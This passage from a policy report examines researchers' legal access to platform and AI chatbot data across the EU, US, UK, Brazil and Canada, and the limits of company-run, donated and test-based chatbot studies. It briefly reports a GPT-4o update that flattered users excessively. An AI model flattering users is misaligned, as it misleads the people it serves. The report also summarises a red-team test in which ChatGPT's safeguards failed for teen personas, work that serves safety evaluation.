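PATA would also require platforms to publish information for everyone. The FTC would write rules requiring a searchable collection of widely seen posts. The collection would show each post's views and engagement, and whether the platform had amplified or restricted it. A post would need at least 10,000 viewers to count as widely seen, but the collection would also include posts by large public accounts. Platforms would also have to publish an advertising archive, moderation statistics, and descriptions of their main datasets, which would help researchers decide what to request.

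The most useful of these disclosures may be a random sample of public posts weighted by views, which Motyl and colleagues found missing from the companies' research interfaces. Unlike a collection of popular posts, such a sample would let researchers estimate how many views a type of content receives across the platform. Suppose they check 10,000 sampled views and find that 150, or 1.5%, were of false claims about voting. The 95% margin of error is about 0.24 percentage points. If the platform's public posts received 20 billion views that month, about 300 million of those views were of false claims about voting, give or take 48 million.

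PATA offers a safe harbour to researchers who collect their own data. Under the 2023 text, nobody could sue or prosecute a person for scraping public information, running test accounts or collecting data from consenting volunteers. To qualify, a project would have to aim to inform the public, protect users' privacy, and avoid misleading users or straining the platform's systems. Information would still count as public if users had to log in to see it. The safe harbour would also cover journalists. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* supports the current bill because of this protection.

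The 2023 wording would probably have protected the Center for Countering Digital Hate from X's lawsuit, if a court accepted that its project met the conditions. It would have helped Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy less, because Facebook disabled their accounts, and a rule against lawsuits does not stop a platform from doing that or from blocking test accounts.

Coons has also tried to pass the safe harbour separately. A 2025 U.S. Senate amendment he drafted for a new version of the STOP CSAM Act would stop platforms from suing over this kind of collection, even when it broke their terms of service. It would expressly protect accounts used to show what a platform recommends to minors, and bar government agencies from forcing researchers to hand over data about individuals for investigations. Because the amendment would not require companies to disclose anything, it would avoid most of the constitutional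 objections to PATA.

### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment protects American companies from being forced to speak as well as censorship. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in its own protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its content standards. It left open whether this holds for a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Both laws also required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions, and the Court told the lower courts to ask whether this requirement unduly burdened the platforms' expression.

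*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a requirement closer to PATA's public reports. California had required large platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because the reports made companies state their position on controversial subjects. The court suggested that a narrower law might require companies to disclose a sample of removed posts without any explanation. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

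Under PATA, platforms would report moderation statistics by the categories in their own policies, so they would not have to define hate speech. But the 2023 text would also require them to rank the signals in their feeds by importance and assess how much various metrics matter to company decisions. Companies would have to describe their own judgments in those reports, and a court might well find the requirement too similar to California's.

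Supporters of vetted access can reply that it doesn't require platforms to make a statement. A platform would give existing records to researchers, who would draw their own conclusions and have to keep the data confidential. This is a good argument, but it can't rest on confidentiality alone. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court ruled against another California law, which made companies write reports for the state on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The public would not have seen the reports, but the companies would still have had to give opinions about content. A platform doesn't have to give such an opinion to hand over a log of which videos appeared on a screen.

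A company could still argue that the prospect of outside scrutiny would influence its editorial choices, or that preparing the data was too burdensome. PATA bans requests that cause undue burden, which should weaken the second argument. Vetted access and samples of posts look easier to defend than written reports about ranking. No American court appears to have tested a duty like PATA's, and no state appears to have passed one. A Minnesota law requires platforms to publish information about some of their product experiments, but it does not give researchers access to the underlying data.

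### US opposition to the DSA

In a 2023 joint statement quoted by Perrino, the two governments agreed that it was "crucially important" for independent teams to be able to investigate platforms. The Biden administration appeared to want American researchers to have access that matched what the DSA provides.

The Trump administration opposes the DSA as a whole. It argues that the law unfairly penalises American companies and that, because companies tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, European pressure to remove posts also affects what Americans can say to one another. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the decision an attack on American platforms and the American people.

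On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. Thierry Breton had overseen the DSA as a European commissioner. Imran Ahmed heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and Clare Melford heads the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon lead HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed.

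The European Commission condemned the bans and said the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market. It says the DSA is not a censorship law and does not apply outside the EU. HateAid's leaders called the decision an act of repression. Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The American concern about worldwide effects has some basis. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton sent Musk a letter warning him about his duties under the DSA. The Commission distanced itself from the letter. This episode supports an objection to pressure to remove posts, but giving scientists records of what users saw does not remove any posts, and a study could just as easily show that a platform suppresses conservative views. The DSA also applies to companies from outside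 the United States. Banning people for campaigning is hard to justify as a defense of free speech, even if their campaigns led advertisers to leave American companies.

The bans may deter foreign researchers who live in the United States or travel there, although they were not aimed at people for requesting data under the DSA. Reuters reported the same month that the department had told consular staff to look for work in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety when assessing applicants for skilled-worker visas. De Vreese and Tromble list these transatlantic tensions among the pressures on the EU's access rules and urge Europeans not to redesign the system in response. Republican support for PATA suggests that the American dispute is more about who makes the rules than about whether researchers should see the data.

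### Brazil and Canada

Brazil has gone further than the UK or the United States. Its Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, Law 15.211 of 2025, took effect in March 2026. It requires online services to give academic, scientific and journalistic institutions free access to the data they need to study how those services affect children's rights. The institutions may not use the data commercially, and regulations set the detailed criteria. TikTok's research programme lists Brazil only for work on young people's safety, probably because of this law.

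An index by NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, compared access in Brazil, the EU and the UK and found it consistently lowest in Brazil. The index came out in April, too soon to judge the new law. It also found that the same companies offer meaningfully more access where the law requires it.

Canada's proposed Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, would have let a new regulator accredit organisations whose main purpose was research, education or advocacy on online harm. Accredited organisations could have consulted inventories of each platform's data and then asked the regulator to order access for a specific research project. The inventories would have helped applicants avoid a problem found in the EU, where researchers must justify requests for data they know little about. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.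 Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, as passed, has no comparable clause.

### The access regimes compared

The PATA row follows the 2023 text, apart from its status.

| Regime | Eligible researchers | Data | Who decides | Legal protection | Sanctions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public data | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Data accessible in the platform's interface, for research on systemic risks in the EU | The platform | Commission holds that terms may not ban scraping by eligible researchers | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force; X fined |
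| DSA, non-public data | Members of research organisations, approved for one project | Any data needed to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them | The national coordinator where the platform is based | Platform has a legal duty to share, which gives it a basis under the GDPR | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force; no reported approvals |
| UK, 2025 Act | Anyone not working on behalf of a regulated service, unless regulations narrow this | Information for research into online safety | Ofcom or another body | No safe harbour for scraping | Regulations can create fines and offences | Power in force but unused |
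| US, PATA | Researchers at US universities and non-profits; journalists too for scraping | Data needed for a public-interest project, except private messages, biometrics and precise location | NSF and FTC | Protection from lawsuits and prosecution for scraping, test accounts and donated data; immunity for platforms that comply | FTC penalties; court orders to release data | In committee |
| Brazil, Law 15.211 | Academic, scientific, technological and journalistic institutions | Data needed to study effects on children's rights | Regulations set the criteria | No safe harbour for scraping in the access clause | Up to 10% of revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per breach | In force since March 2026 |
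| Canada, Bill C-63 | Accredited research, education and advocacy organisations | Inventories of data, then specified data for a research project | A new Digital Safety Commission | No safe harbour for scraping in the access clauses | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater | Lapsed in January 2025 |

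## Access to data about AI chatbots

Many people see the same post on a social network, so a researcher can collect it from outside. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes each answer for one user in a private conversation. Outsiders therefore have no feed to scrape and no public count of how many people got similar answers.

The company that runs a chatbot keeps the conversations, the requests its model refused, and the scores of classifiers that flag dangerous exchanges. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the calculation to check the estimate.

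Chatbot companies also test changes on their users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the update, while some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. Outsiders know about these results only because OpenAI described them.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

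On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but it defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. In a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web when it answers.

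OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both figures count only people who used ChatGPT's search features.

The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives it as the end of December. Researchers therefore still had no right to ChatGPT's data under Article 40 in early December.

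It is unclear whether the Commission will apply the DSA's duties to all of ChatGPT or only to its search features. The Commission had still not published its decision two days after making it, when Mast (2026) commented on it in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the user count was for ChatGPT's search features, while the designation simply names ChatGPT.

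If a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT for a 500-calorie diet and the model searches the web before it answers, the exchange clearly involves the search function. If the model answers from what it learned in training, OpenAI could argue that the exchange is outside the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, a precedent that would help OpenAI.

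But they also point out that Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from a service's "related systems", and they think the chat function may be one. This is a good argument, because a single conversation can move between searching and ordinary chat, and a researcher who received only the searches would often miss part of it.

### What Article 40 could give researchers

Article 40(12) covers data that are publicly accessible in a service's interface, which on ChatGPT excludes almost every conversation. Conversations that users have shared through a public link might be an exception. In mid-2025 thousands of these appeared in Google's search results, some with names and details of people's health, and OpenAI removed the option that let search engines list them. Anyone could open these pages, but many of the people who made them probably had not expected strangers to read them.

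It is harder to say whether ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible. No page displays them, but a researcher could argue that they qualify because anyone can get one by typing a question. If the Commission agreed, its position on scraping in the X case suggests that OpenAI could not forbid eligible researchers to send ChatGPT thousands of questions automatically. No authority appears to have ruled on this. Even if allowed, automated questioning would show researchers only how ChatGPT responds to their own questions, not what other people ask.

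For that, researchers would need to apply for non-public data under Article 40(4), and the Irish regulator would decide on the application. A team could ask for a sample of conversations with teenagers, the safety scores attached to them, or A/B tests of a new safeguard. Vermeulen and Lemoine also see value in studying how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, since the DSA treats harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk.

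The delegated act's examples come mainly from feeds and online shops. They do not mention chatbot conversations, but the list is open-ended, so the omission should not block a request. Mast points out that legislators wrote the DSA as a whole for services that distribute other people's content, whereas a chatbot also produces its own. Applicants will also have little to guide them. According to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, outsiders understand the data structures of search engines much less well than those of social media.

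### The request for data on Google's AI summaries

AI features were among the main subjects of the 49 applications that national coordinators had received by 19 May 2026, though the European Commission did not say how many applications concerned AI features. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes one known application, about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. The organisation sent it to the German coordinator in October 2025, the week the procedure opened. It had tried once before, in February 2024, with a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, but the rules it needed were not in place for another 20 months.

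AlgorithmWatch wants to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read the summary. It fears that news sites will lose the traffic that pays for their reporting. It also found summaries that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. AlgorithmWatch hopes the procedure will let outsiders see the data behind companies' own risk assessments.

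Click totals alone would not show whether summaries reduce visits to websites, because Google decides which searches get a summary. Suppose it shows summaries mostly for simple questions, and that even without summaries, people would visit a website after 30% of the searches that now get one and 60% of the others. The data would show a gap of 30 percentage points even if summaries had no effect. A/B tests in which Google randomly withheld the summaries would be much better evidence.

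AlgorithmWatch had applied for vetted-researcher access, but coordinators had approved nobody by mid-September 2026, although Vermeulen and Lemoine write that it is already using this access. PPC Land reports that the German coordinator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, six of which were withdrawn. It does not report whether AlgorithmWatch's was one of the six.

### Four substitutes for the logs

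Until such requests succeed, outsiders have to rely on data that companies publish, data that users donate and the answers they get by questioning chatbots. The table compares two examples of company data and one example from each of the other sources.

| | Size | Who chose the sample | Who chose the categories | Can others check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage study, 2025 | About 1.1 million conversations | OpenAI | OpenAI staff and academic co-authors | No, the conversations are closed |
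| Claude pilot, 2026 | About 250,000 conversations per team | Anthropic | Outside teams wrote the questions; Claude grouped many of the answers | Totals are public; the conversations are closed |
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations | Users who accepted free access in return for sharing | Whoever studies it | Yes, anyone can read the conversations |
| Test of ChatGPT with teenage personas, 2025 | 1,200 answers | The testers wrote the prompts | The testers | Others can repeat the prompts, but the model has changed |

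OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Software sorted the messages so that no researcher had to read them. The sample left out users who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their conversations and those who said they were under 18, so the study cannot answer questions about children. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying of such company reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

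Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has gone further by letting outside researchers choose what to ask about users' conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions, such as what task a user was working on. Claude answered them for every sampled conversation from April and May 2026, and the team received only the resulting categories and counts. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over tasks that affected others or were hard to undo.

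Anthropic still controlled much of the process. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it picked groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which results to share. It altered or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended categories, mostly, it says, because they described ways around its safeguards. It could ask the groups to correct inaccuracies but had no right to block unwelcome findings.

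A more basic weakness is that nobody could compare Claude's labels with the conversations. If p is the true share of conversations of some kind, s the share of those that the model catches and f the share of all others that it flags by mistake, then

measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 0.2% of conversations concern self-harm, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The measured share is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8%, or about 1.2%, six times the true share. Anthropic warns of this kind of mistake in its guidance, noting that Claude's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems and that Claude will report a fault in every conversation if a question asks for one. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories.

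### Donated conversations and outside tests

Researchers can read the conversations in WildChat, a dataset whose creators offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their logs. Being able to read the conversations makes errors easy to find, but the people who accepted were not typical users. Anthropic had its partners practise on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations, which include less casual and creative writing.

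People who already use a chatbot can also download their history and donate it. CSMaP's *Beyond Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies make this easy, on the grounds that it raises few legal concerns. Reuel's AI Observatory instead pools real conversations on a public platform. Donation would suit studies of common uses better than rare ones. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is right, a panel of 1,000 typical users would include one or two people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning. These people may also be especially unwilling to donate.

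Outsiders can look for rare failures by posing as users. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The safeguards often failed on those prompts, but the testers chose them to find failures, and the API may lack protections that the app has. The 53% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often teenagers' conversations are harmful.

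### Protection for people who test chatbots

A tester who asks a chatbot for dangerous advice may be breaking the company's rules. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six restrict what users may enter and what they may do with the output, and all prohibit reverse engineering, with some exceptions. The company can close the tester's account, and the tester may also fear a lawsuit.

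In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the companies' rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked companies to protect these researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, and by giving anyone who is suspended a fair appeal. Without this protection, a company that had promised not to sue could still end a critical study by suspending the researcher's account. More than 100 researchers signed a supporting letter.

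Companies can object that a criminal who wants instructions for a weapon will also claim to be doing research. Third-party vetting partly answers this objection, and the proposal would not protect people who misuse what they find. It is harder to protect a journalist or an amateur who discovers a flaw without first applying for approval.

The response has been limited. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI changed its terms to protect academic safety research after reading an early draft of their paper, though some ambiguity remained. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five providers in November 2025 and found that they still differed greatly in how strict and specific they were, with particular complications for security research and psychological studies.

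The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly matches the proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service. However, the companies assess who qualifies for access under the code.

American law offers researchers less. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI models from the rules against bypassing digital locks, after the Copyright Office found that researchers' difficulties came mostly from other causes, such as account bans. PATA's protection for scraping and test accounts would probably not apply to most chatbots, because the bill covers services whose users interact with one another's content.

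### Conversations are more intimate than posts

People write social media posts for others to read, but they may tell a chatbot about an illness or an affair they have kept from everyone else. They also paste in medical letters and messages from friends who haven't agreed to share them. Removing the account name does little to protect privacy when the text itself contains a name, an employer and a diagnosis. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) warns that direct access to chat logs can cause serious privacy problems, and suggests technical protections such as clean rooms, a type of secure environment.

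Chatbot conversations are less private than they feel because company reviewers read some of them. Google warns Gemini's users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, companies can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after a user deletes them, and one company may keep safety scores for seven years but the flagged conversations for only two. A researcher who requested old records might then receive the scores without the text needed to check them. The fact that these reviewers read chats weakens the claim that nobody else can ever do so safely, although it does not give outsiders a right to read them.

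Sharing only totals can protect users' privacy well. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of its pilot, and they identified none. However, readers have to trust the labels behind the totals.

Researchers could check some of those labels by reading a small number of conversations under supervision. In the self-harm example, about 15% of the flagged conversations are genuine. A vetted team that read 400 of them at random in a secure environment could measure that share to within about 3.5 percentage points, and would find that most of the flags were wrong. Finding the cases that the model missed would be much more intrusive. Only about one unflagged conversation in 5,000 is genuine, so the team would have to read tens of thousands of strangers' conversations to find a handful.
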